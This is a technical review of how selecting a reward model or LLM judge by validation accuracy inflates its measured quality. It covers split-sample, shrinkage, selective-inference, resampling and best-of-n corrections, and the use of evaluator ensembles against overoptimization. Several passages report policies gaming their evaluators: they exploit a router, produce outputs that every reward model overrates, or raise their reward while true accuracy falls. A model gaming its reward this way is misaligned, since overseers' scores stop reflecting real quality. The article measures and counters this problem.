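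No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a routed pool while tracking a separate gold reward. The closest is *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which mixes several models instead of routing between them. It sets their weights to maximise the expected gold reward, estimated from a few samples. The chosen weights may look best on those samples partly by chance, so the optimizer's curse applies to their estimated reward too.

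A direct test would train four copies of one policy on the same prompts. The first would use a fixed evaluator, the second a randomly chosen one, the third a router that reads only prompts, and the fourth a router that also reads responses. A gold reward not used in training would score every checkpoint. If the fourth copy exploits its router, the gap between its evaluator score and its gold reward should grow faster than the third copy's, and the router should increasingly send its responses to evaluators that overrate them. If varying the evaluator reduces exploitation, the gap should grow more slowly with random choice than with a fixed evaluator.

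## How can the reported quality be corrected?

A developer who picks an evaluator for its high measured accuracy needs a less biased estimate of that accuracy before deciding how far to trust the evaluator's scores. There are four main ways to get one: measure the winner on labels that weren't used to pick it, move noisy estimates towards an average, work out how a winner's measured accuracy is distributed, or simulate the selection by resampling the data. These methods rest on different assumptions, and most correct the estimate without changing which evaluator is chosen.

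### Measuring the winner on other labels

The simplest correction is to split the labelled items in half, pick the evaluator with the highest accuracy on one half, and report its accuracy on the other. Luck on the first half doesn't affect accuracy on the second, so the reported figure is right on average. This works for any selection rule and any distribution of errors, as long as both halves come from the same source and nothing in the second half affected the choice.

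The cost is that each half has fewer labels. Suppose four reward models have true accuracies that average 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer has 100 labelled questions. The normal model used earlier gives these averages:

| | Choose and measure on all 100 | Choose on 50, measure on the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's true accuracy | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| Winner's reported accuracy | 81.8% | 78.3% |
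| Standard error of one model's measured accuracy | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |

Splitting the data removes an overstatement of 2.9 points but makes the choice slightly worse and the measurement noisier. In other cases, splitting can worsen the choice much more. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated data based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites, and found that using only half of the data to pick the best site lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by more than 25%.

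Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost information by swapping the halves. The developer picks a winner on the first half and measures it on the second, then picks on the second and measures on the first, and averages the two results. This uses every label for both picking and measuring, but never for the same winner. The developer may pick a different reward model on each half, so the average estimates the quality to expect from a choice made with 50 labels. If the developer then makes the final choice with all 100, the estimate will be slightly too low, by 0.6 points in this example.

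*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) uses cross-fitting to decide whether to replace a prediction model with an updated version. The procedure picks an update on two thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating so that each third is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. On 11 datasets, 19.1% of the updates that showed any validation gain were no better than the old model on separate data, compared with 1.1% of the updates that the procedure accepted.

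Cross-fitting probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because the cautious estimate and the minimum gain also block small, uncertain improvements. Across Sunaryono's five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of the updates with a validation gain of half a point or less were false improvements. The data were also fairly plentiful, typically 1,800 rows for choosing and judging. Hu and Tang's similar select-then-confirm rule showed no advantage with only 16 items to divide.

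### The double estimator

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same idea during learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation. It updates an estimate using the highest estimated value among the actions available next. That maximum tends to be too high, and it becomes part of the new estimate, so errors can accumulate.

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, that learn from separate experience. Set A picks the action with the highest value, and set B supplies the value of that action. If a* is the action that A picks, then

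average of B's estimate for a* = average true value of a* ≤ true value of the best action

The estimate is therefore unbiased for the chosen action's value, but on average it is below the best action's value whenever A might pick a worse action.

In a roulette simulation, a player could walk away or place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

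A router could likewise keep two records for each evaluator, one for choosing and one for reporting. The reporting record would be noisier than a single combined record. Van Hasselt's later paper, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), compares the highest sample average with cross-validation, which also separates choosing from measuring. The variance of cross-validation can be reduced considerably, but doing so risks a large bias.

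### Moving noisy estimates towards an average

Shrinkage uses all the labels for both jobs and corrects the result with an assumption about how good evaluators usually are. If true accuracies have a mean of M and a standard deviation of s, and a measured accuracy V has a standard error of e, the corrected estimate is

M + (V − M) × s² / (s² + e²)

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's work, presents shrinkage as their remedy. Shrinkage needs no separate adjustment for selection, because once the developer has taken every measured accuracy into account, learning which one was highest adds no information.

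A reader's comment below the post gives an example in which shrinkage changes the choice. Ten boxes carry estimates of how many gold coins they hold. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Similarly, a developer might have one evaluator with thousands of labels and nine new ones with a few dozen each.

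The nine noisy estimates have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 7% of the variance seems to come from real differences between the boxes. Keeping 7% of the highest estimate's lead over the mean lowers it from 60 to 49.4, which makes the exact box the better choice. All nine noisy boxes in fact held 45 coins.

This calculation estimated the prior, meaning the assumed distribution of true values, from the boxes themselves. Statisticians call that empirical Bayes. A developer with only two or three evaluators has to get the prior from somewhere else, and the answer can depend on it. In the earlier example, model A got 80% of 400 questions right and model B got 85% of 20. Shrinkage put A ahead, but other reasonable priors put B ahead:

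| Assumed true accuracies | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 75%, standard deviation 5 points | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| Mean 75%, standard deviation 10 points | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| Standard deviation 5 points, mean 75% for older models like A and 80% for newer ones like B | 79.2% | 81.1% |

Twenty labels for B are too few to show which row is right. Andrews and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods remove the winner's curse on average over the assumed prior, but can leave an upward or downward bias for particular true values. They tested an empirical Bayes method on estimates of how well children from poor families do as adults in different American neighbourhoods. In simulations of 50 urban areas, the method's intervals contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the area. This percentage tended to be lower in areas where a normal distribution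 fitted the neighbourhoods poorly.

### How a winning score is distributed

Selective inference needs no prior. It asks which true accuracies could plausibly have produced the winner's score, given that the evaluator won. Suppose the winner's measured accuracy is x, with a normal error of standard deviation e, and the runner-up's is L. Had the first evaluator scored below L, it would not have won, so its possible scores follow a normal distribution with everything below L cut off. If its true accuracy is μ and the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that a winning score is at least x is

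(1 − Φ((x − μ)/e)) / (1 − Φ((L − μ)/e))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The value of μ that makes this chance 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low. The values that make it 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

For example, suppose the winner gets 80 of 100 questions right, so that e is 4 points. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8% regardless of how the other evaluators did. The conditional interval depends heavily on the runner-up:

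| Runner-up's accuracy | Estimate for the winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 80.0% | 71.8% to 87.8% |
| 76% | 78.7% | 64.3% to 87.7% |
| 79% | 69.7% | 20.7% to 86.2% |

The correction changes almost nothing after a clear win, because an evaluator this good would nearly always have beaten the runner-up. But when the win is narrow, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. An evaluator with a much lower true accuracy would seldom reach the runner-up's 79%, but when it did, it would usually score only just above that. A score of 80% is therefore compatible with a very wide range of true accuracies.

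*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes this "exploding interval problem" in terms of p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the evaluator were no better than some baseline, such as guessing. The conditional method shows at the 10% level that the winner beats the baseline only if the winner's p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. When two excellent evaluators have similar scores, the method can therefore fail to show that the winner is better than guessing, although each would pass easily alone. In the table's last row, for example, the interval includes 50%.

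Andrews and colleagues developed a hybrid method to avoid such results. It starts with intervals wide enough to cover every option's true value at once, whichever option wins. It then limits the conditional interval to roughly that range. They compared the methods on the neighbourhood data, where the aim was to estimate how much higher children's adult incomes would be in the neighbourhoods that looked best. These are averages over the 50 areas, in percentile points of income:

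| Method | Estimated gain | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid method gives a weaker guarantee in return. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid method's intervals have the promised accuracy only on average over all the options that might have won, not for each possible winner separately. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, add that the method needs normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, and that its intervals stay somewhat wider than ordinary ones even when the winner is obvious. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the selection instead. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, and choices nearly as good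 as those made by taking the highest scores.

A correction can also show that luck is not the main reason a winner's result fails to replicate. In JOBSTART, the San Jose training site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to replicate its programme at 12 other sites found no benefit. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time. But when Andrews and colleagues applied the conditional and hybrid corrections to the real data, the results barely changed. They concluded that the winner's curse alone couldn't account for the failed replication.

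These methods require an explicit selection rule, because the formula depends on which scores would have led to a different choice. "Pick the judge with the highest accuracy on these 100 questions" is such a rule. A developer who reads some of the errors, rewords one judge's prompt and drops another judge because its answers seem odd is not following one. LASeR follows a definite algorithm, but its choice depends on the whole history of training losses, so it would be very hard to calculate which scores would have changed that choice.

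### Resampling the validation items

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias by repeating the selection on random subsets of the data. The paper develops the method for public leaderboards, which rank language models by their average scores on a fixed set of tasks.

For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the method draws 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models on this smaller set. It records how much better the winner did there than on the full benchmark. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the differences, and multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck affects a score based on 500 tasks less than one based on 268. The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score.

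Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, which preserves any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. Two equally good models will usually have slightly different scores by chance, and resampling all 500 tasks would treat that gap as real. The draws are therefore smaller than the benchmark, which adds noise and gives the gap less influence on which model wins.

On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. The method lowered both scores to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

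To test the method, the researchers split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half. They ranked the models on one half, applied the correction, and checked the leader's score on the other half, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

They also compared several corrections in a simulation of SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true score:

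| Correction | Average overstatement of the winner | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Resampling with full-size draws | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Resampling with smaller draws | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

The half-split correction ranks the models on all the tasks and uses the splits only to estimate the bias, so it avoids the worse choice that ordinary splitting causes. Empirical Bayes probably did poorly because its prior covered all 173 models. With so many weak models, the true scores vary widely, so the formula treats nearly all of the leader's advantage as real. But the top models are about equally good, and much of the order among them is due to luck.

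Even the best correction left a typical error of about 1.5 points, because removing the average bias doesn't remove the noise in any single score. The method also doesn't change the ranking. It reports how often each model came first in the resamples, which shows how uncertain the ranking is but not which model is better.

The same calculation would work for evaluators, with labelled items in place of tasks. It assumes a fixed pool and independent items, so it would not correct for a developer having tuned a judge's prompt on those items. It is also unreliable with few labels. Two of the benchmarks had 50 tasks each, which left 25 for choosing. The correction removed 4.6 points of a 7.8-point overstatement on one, and subtracted 5.9 points on the other, where the overstatement was 4.4. With 25 labels for each kind of item, a router's corrections could be off by similar amounts.

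### Correcting a best-of-n score

When a judge samples its verdicts, its score for the same response can vary between calls. A best-of-n system can therefore score each response several times and return the one with the highest average. That average still tends to be higher than the average the judge would give the same response on new calls. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, worked out when a developer can correct this overestimate using only the scores already collected.

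Suppose each response has three scores. The developer picks a winner using two of the scores and records the winner's remaining score, then repeats this for the other two pairs of scores. The average of the three recorded scores is an unbiased estimate of the quality of a system that picks responses using two scores each.

The estimate is biased for a system that uses all three scores. Shah and Li prove that K scores per response allow an unbiased estimate only for selection that uses fewer than K of them, unless the developer assumes more about how the scores are distributed. For two responses, this limit holds even if the developer knows that the errors are normally distributed and how large they tend to be.

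The proof is short for a judge that only passes or fails responses. If it passes a response with probability p, the average of any statistic based on K of its scores is a polynomial in p with no power higher than p^K. If the system selects using J scores, the quantity to estimate contains the power p^(J+1), with J factors from the scores that decide the choice and one from the value of the winner. The two polynomials can be equal only if K is at least J + 1.

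Scoring the winning response once more, after selection, corrects the reported quality. With 16 responses and three scores each, the system already makes 48 calls to the judge. A 49th call gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, even when all three earlier scores were used to select it. A single score is noisy, but the noise averages out over many prompts.

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For two equally good responses with 16 scores each, the higher average overstates the winner's quality by 0.14 standard deviations of a single score, but its typical error is 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the unbiased rotating estimate. A developer who wants the best guess for one prompt might accept the bias, but over thousands of prompts the noise would average out and the bias would remain.

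The guarantee also requires independent scores. Shah and Li simulated scores with an error of standard deviation 0.4. The rotating estimate was too high by 0.14 when repeated errors on the same response had a correlation of 0.4, and by 0.24 when the correlation was 0.8. In the extreme case, a reward model always gives the same response the same score, so the held-out score is identical to the one used to make the choice and the rotation corrects nothing.

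Even with independent scores, the estimate is only of the judge's average score. A judge that scores long answers too high will keep doing so on repeated calls. Correcting that error requires some measure of true quality.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, need one true outcome per prompt, such as whether an ordinary response to a maths problem was correct. They weight each outcome by how much more often best-of-n would return that response than ordinary sampling would. If a share F of ordinary responses to the same prompt have lower scores, and ties are negligible, the weight is

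n × F^(n − 1)

With n = 8, a response that outscores 90% of the others gets a weight of 3.8, and a median response gets 0.06. When n is large, a few responses get most of the total weight, so the estimate becomes noisy. The full method reduces the noise with a model that predicts the outcomes, and uses the observed outcomes to correct the model's errors.

On school maths problems, the reward model's score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score couldn't show where to stop. One of the paper's rules for choosing n is to calculate a cautious lower limit on the true improvement for each candidate value, then pick the n with the highest limit, or return a single response if no limit is above zero. The limits account for the developer comparing several values of n, so this correction can change the decision as well as the reported figure.

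### Can a model replace fresh outcomes?

True outcomes are hard to obtain, so researchers often use a model to predict what would have happened under a different decision. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, the study that included the refugee-matching simulation, also reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*. Each paper reported how much a decision rule learned from data would help. All but two measured the benefit with a predictive model, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to measure their benefit.

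Many of the papers defended this by saying that the model was accurate or that its results were stable. The review shows that neither is enough, even if a separate model trained on separate data is used for the evaluation. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily until the dose reaches 90% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the full dose. A straight line fits most of the data well but keeps rising, so it recommends the full dose and predicts 95% of the best possible benefit, when the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data would be almost identical, so evaluating with it would not reveal the error.

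Data splitting removes errors that differ by chance between the two halves of the data, but here both models make the same error. In the refugee simulation, the spurious gains were about 60%. The review recommends using real outcomes from randomly assigned cases. The researcher keeps the refugees whose actual city matches the one the new rule would have chosen, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to be assigned there. This estimate is unbiased, but it was very noisy with 43 cities.

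A developer could make the same mistake with a router such as Jury-on-Demand by reporting the average predicted reliability of the judges it chose. A second predictor trained on other labels might share the first one's errors, such as relying too much on answer length. Checking the chosen judges against labels avoids this problem. It is easier than checking refugee assignments because a developer can run every judge on the same labelled item and see which ones were right, whereas each refugee is placed in only one city.

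That advantage disappears when the developer wants to know how much a policy gains from training with a router. A training run shows only what the policy learned from the evaluators the router chose. To find out how a policy would have turned out with another router, the developer has to train a second policy with it and grade both policies against the true standard.

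## Is it safer to combine evaluators than to choose one?

Giving every evaluator equal weight removes the selection gap, because no evaluator gains influence through a lucky validation result. But best-of-n can still return a response whose combined score is too high. How often that happens depends on the rule for combining the scores and on whether the evaluators make different mistakes.

### Four ways to combine scores

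Suppose three evaluators score three answers to the same prompt. Answer A is good and ordinary, B is excellent but unusual, and C is bad. Evaluator 3 underrates B and greatly overrates C.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Evaluator 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Evaluator 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Minimum | 6 | 4 | 2 |
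| Mean minus half the variance | 6.6 | 4.6 | −1.3 |
| First-place votes | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A router that picked evaluator 3 would return C, the bad answer. All four combining rules avoid C. The mean and the majority vote return B, the best answer. The minimum and the penalised mean return A, because both mark B down heavily for evaluator 3's low score.

The mean protects less against very large errors. Reward model scores have no upper limit, and if evaluator 3 gave C a score of 18, C's mean would rise to 7.7 and it would win. The other three rules would still reject it.

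*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean are versions of one cautious rule. For K evaluators with scores s_1 to s_K, the rule gives the combined score

−β log[(e^(−s_1/β) + … + e^(−s_K/β)) / K]

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much weight to give low scores when evaluators disagree.

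### The first experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three score-based rules with a setup like Gao and colleagues'. A seven-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five small reward models on these labels, starting from the same pretrained model and varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

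In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, combining five reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the models' scores were combined by taking their mean, but not when the minimum or the penalised mean was used.

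In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the final gold score. Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean apparently moved the policy towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

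These gains are relative to the average single reward model. A developer who picked one by validation accuracy might do better than that average, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining reward models is better than choosing one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data.

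The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Validation accuracy would therefore have given a developer little basis for choosing among them. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

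Combining them helped. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the starting policy this often, according to the larger reward model:

| Reward used for best-of-n | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best of the combination rules tested, and taking the minimum was worse overall. In reinforcement learning, the scores from the larger reward model sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most often when training used a single reward model and least often when it used an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more of this decline than the larger reward model's scores did, probably because the larger model was trained on the same preference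 data as the ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the policies' writing that ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so their combined scores were higher too.

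The source of the labels may explain the two studies' conclusions. Coste and colleagues used labels produced by the gold reward, so a bias in its preferences could not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks, and such data can contain misleading patterns that every reward model learns. The models may also extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy's responses no longer resemble the training data, and then they agree on wrong scores.

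### How many independent opinions does a pool contain?

The benefit of averaging depends on the correlation between evaluators' errors. If K evaluators have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error in their mean has variance

σ² × [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K]

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, but the second approaches ρσ². In the earlier best-of-16 model, an evaluator with a score error of 1 inflated the winning score by 1.25. Averaging four such evaluators lowers the inflation to 0.40 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited pool would leave inflation of about 0.72.

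Measuring disagreement can't reveal the part of their error that evaluators share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof. If every evaluator overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as accurate evaluators would give a response that was truly two points better. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so penalizing disagreement doesn't protect against shared error.

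Language-model judges appear to share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on four tasks. Three tasks involved the logical relation between short texts, with 100 human labels per item, and the fourth was RewardBench. On the first task, the correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using judges from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs on that task each included models from two developers.

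| Task | Best single judge | Majority vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% |

Kohli found the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, so these scores are partly luck. But each task had 1,000 items, and with nine equally good judges making independent errors, luck would raise the best score on SNLI by about 1.7 points on average, much less than the 6.5-point difference. A developer with only 25 labels would be far less likely to find the best judge.

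*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar estimate for another pool, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab's experiment is the closest to a direct comparison of choosing and combining. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and five evaluators scored them. The researchers chose the best single evaluator without access to the 120 test problems. Its top-scoring answers were correct on 9 of these problems, compared with 12 for the mean of all five, a difference that could easily be chance. There was clearer evidence that the chosen evaluator overstated the quality of its top-scoring answers more than the mean did, by 0.104 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144).

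Little of that extra inflation seems to come from the choice of evaluator. The excess over the mean averaged 0.107 across all five single evaluators, practically the same as for the chosen one. Relying on one evaluator was apparently worse mainly because nothing averaged out its errors, whether or not its validation record was lucky. The test is limited because the language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt and the researchers chose one evaluator for all items rather than one for each.

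Combining evaluators doesn't prevent overoptimization in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models, one of which was the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell while the average verdict continued to improve.

### Averaging one judge with itself

A cheaper way to combine scores is to call the same judge several times. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested this on 1,753 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones. The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

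| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call per response | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One call, with a task-specific criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight calls, with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |

The criterion was one extra sentence in the judge's instructions, such as a request to check whether each mathematical step was valid. Lail fixed the wording for each subject before the experiments, so the 3.0-point gain doesn't come from trying many versions and keeping the one that scored highest.

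Averaging eight calls added 9.8 points, and averaging three added 6.7. Part of this gain comes from breaking ties. The judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and Lail counted every tie as an error. Averaging cut ties from 353 to 77. If every tie had been between the right response and one other, random tie-breaking would have recovered about ten points for the single call and two for the average. Tie-breaking could therefore account for up to eight of the 9.8 points, and a best-of-n system that already breaks ties at random might gain much less.

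Repeated calls reduce a judge's noise but not its bias. GPT-5.4 mini picked the same winner as the averaged full model on 65% of prompts with one call, 77.5% with five and 78.7% with eight. The two models would probably still disagree on about a fifth of the prompts no matter how many times Lail called the smaller one.

Lail also tried using the smaller model for easy cases and the full model where the smaller one's scores varied most. This gave no reliable gain at comparable cost. The variation was only weakly related to errors, with a correlation of −0.13 with correctness. One version used the variation to decide how many times to call the full model, with an average limit of two calls. It scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the basic cost, worse than averaging eight calls to the smaller model.

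Another version blended the two models' scores. Its accuracy was 83.2% on the data Lail used to tune the blend and 80.2% on about 340 separate prompts. The optimizer's curse predicts such a drop, but with so few separate prompts, chance could also explain it.

### When combining makes things worse

Combining evaluators is a poor use of computation when the additional evaluators add little information. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small judges scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. The jury required three times as many calls, and its lead of 0.06 percentage points came from picking the best of ten juries.

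Weak evaluators can also outvote a specialist. Suppose three evaluators make independent errors:

| Accuracies | Perfect choice of evaluator | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 90% | 83% |
| 80%, 75%, 75% | 80% | 86% |

In the first row, a router does better than the vote if it finds the specialist more than about 73% of the time. In the second row, even a perfect router does worse than the vote. But if the two weaker evaluators in the second row made exactly the same mistakes, they would decide every vote, and the vote's accuracy would fall to 75%. Such differences may be why LASeR and BayesianRouter beat ensembles in their developers' tests, while averaging works better in other pools.

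*CoEval* (2026) tested how weak judges affect a panel's accuracy by adding six random scorers to a panel of four judges. The accuracy measure for the panel's plain average fell to 0.16. Weighting each judge by its agreement with the others kept the measure at 0.25.

Differences in scale cause a separate problem. Preference data don't fix a reward model's zero point, so evaluator 3 in the opening table could score every answer ten points lower. The mean would still rank B first, but evaluator 3 would give every answer its lowest score, so the minimum would depend only on evaluator 3 and select C. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training their reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. If evaluator 3 instead used a scale ten times as wide, its scores would dominate the mean, which would also rank C first.

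In the earlier example of three evaluators that each overrate 10% of responses, taking the minimum score would block any response that only one or two of them overrate. But even when the scales match, it also lets one mistaken evaluator reject a good response, as happened to B. With more evaluators, at least one is more likely to undervalue an unusual but excellent response.

### Designs between choosing and combining

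A developer can reduce the selection gap by choosing a group of evaluators instead of one, because the group includes evaluators with less lucky records. With four equally good evaluators and 100 labelled questions, the single winner's accuracy looks 4.5 points too high on average, while the average accuracy of the top two looks about 2.9 points too high.

Jury-on-Demand, the system that Li and colleagues built, picks a group of judges for each text and has had mixed results. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) used a fixed group, the five of 14 judges that agreed best with human ratings on a quarter of the items, and tested it on the rest. On all three benchmarks, the group's combined scores had a rank correlation with human ratings 0.015 to 0.046 higher than its best member's.

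This differs from Kohli's finding that the best judge matched or beat the panel. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges chose among a few labels, while Ahn's gave graded scores. Averaging graded scores can separate responses that a single judge would rate equally.

The most accurate judges may include several that make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) started with the most accurate judges in a pool of 32 and replaced up to two of them with less accurate but less similar ones. One selection rule raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight cases. But there are 3,646 ways to make at most two replacements in a panel of five, so part of such a small gain could be luck unless it also appears on separate items.

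An agent can also keep every evaluator and weight each by its estimated reliability. If the evaluators make independent errors on two-way choices, the best weight for one with accuracy q is log(q/(1 − q)). In the earlier example of model A (80% of 400 questions) and model B (85% of 20), raw accuracies would give B 25% more weight than A, while the shrunken estimates would give A 10% more weight than B. With weighting, a lucky record would change the weights slightly instead of deciding which evaluator the system uses.

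Ahn's method is the closest tested version, but it learns the weights from the judges' scores without human labels. It gives each item a hidden quality θ and assumes that judge j gives it a score of k or higher with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(α_j θ − β_jk)))

The thresholds β_jk account for how lenient or harsh each judge is. The sensitivity α_j measures how closely a judge's scores follow θ, and a judge's influence grows roughly with α_j². The method shrinks the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero rather than towards the pool's average.

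With five judges and only 50 summaries, this method raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.526 for the plain mean to 0.550. The same model with equal weights gave 0.540, so more than half of the gain came from placing the judges on a common scale rather than from weighting them by reliability. The method also worked well when some judges gave random scores. But it learns reliability from agreement, so judges that share a bias can look reliable.

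Weighting evaluators by their accuracy on labelled items has done less well. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy on items outside the test portion and gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tasks. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlated errors. These helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. No published test appears to have weighted reward models during policy training using shrunken accuracy estimates from small labelled samples.

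A third design uses one default for all items, such as the best evaluator overall or the mean of the pool, and switches to another evaluator only where that evaluator's measured advantage exceeds the noise in the measurement. In the earlier example of evaluators A (82% accurate) and B (78%), a router with 25 labels per kind of item wrongly picked B for 36% of kinds and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. The standard error of the measured difference is about 11 points. If the router switches to B only when B leads by more than that, it switches for about 9% of kinds and loses less than 0.4 points.

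The same threshold also blocks useful switches. If B were truly ten points better on one kind of item, the ordinary router would pick it about 81% of the time and the cautious router only about 45%. Collecting more labels or testing the evaluators on the same items would improve both figures.

This override rule appears to be only a proposal for reward models and judges. Kuncheva's similar method for combining classifiers selects a single classifier only where it clearly outperforms the others. Hu and Tang used a significance test to apply the same caution to rewritten instructions, but the test missed much of the available gain. Lail's escalation rule also overrides a default, but based on variation in the judge's scores rather than a measured advantage on labelled items.
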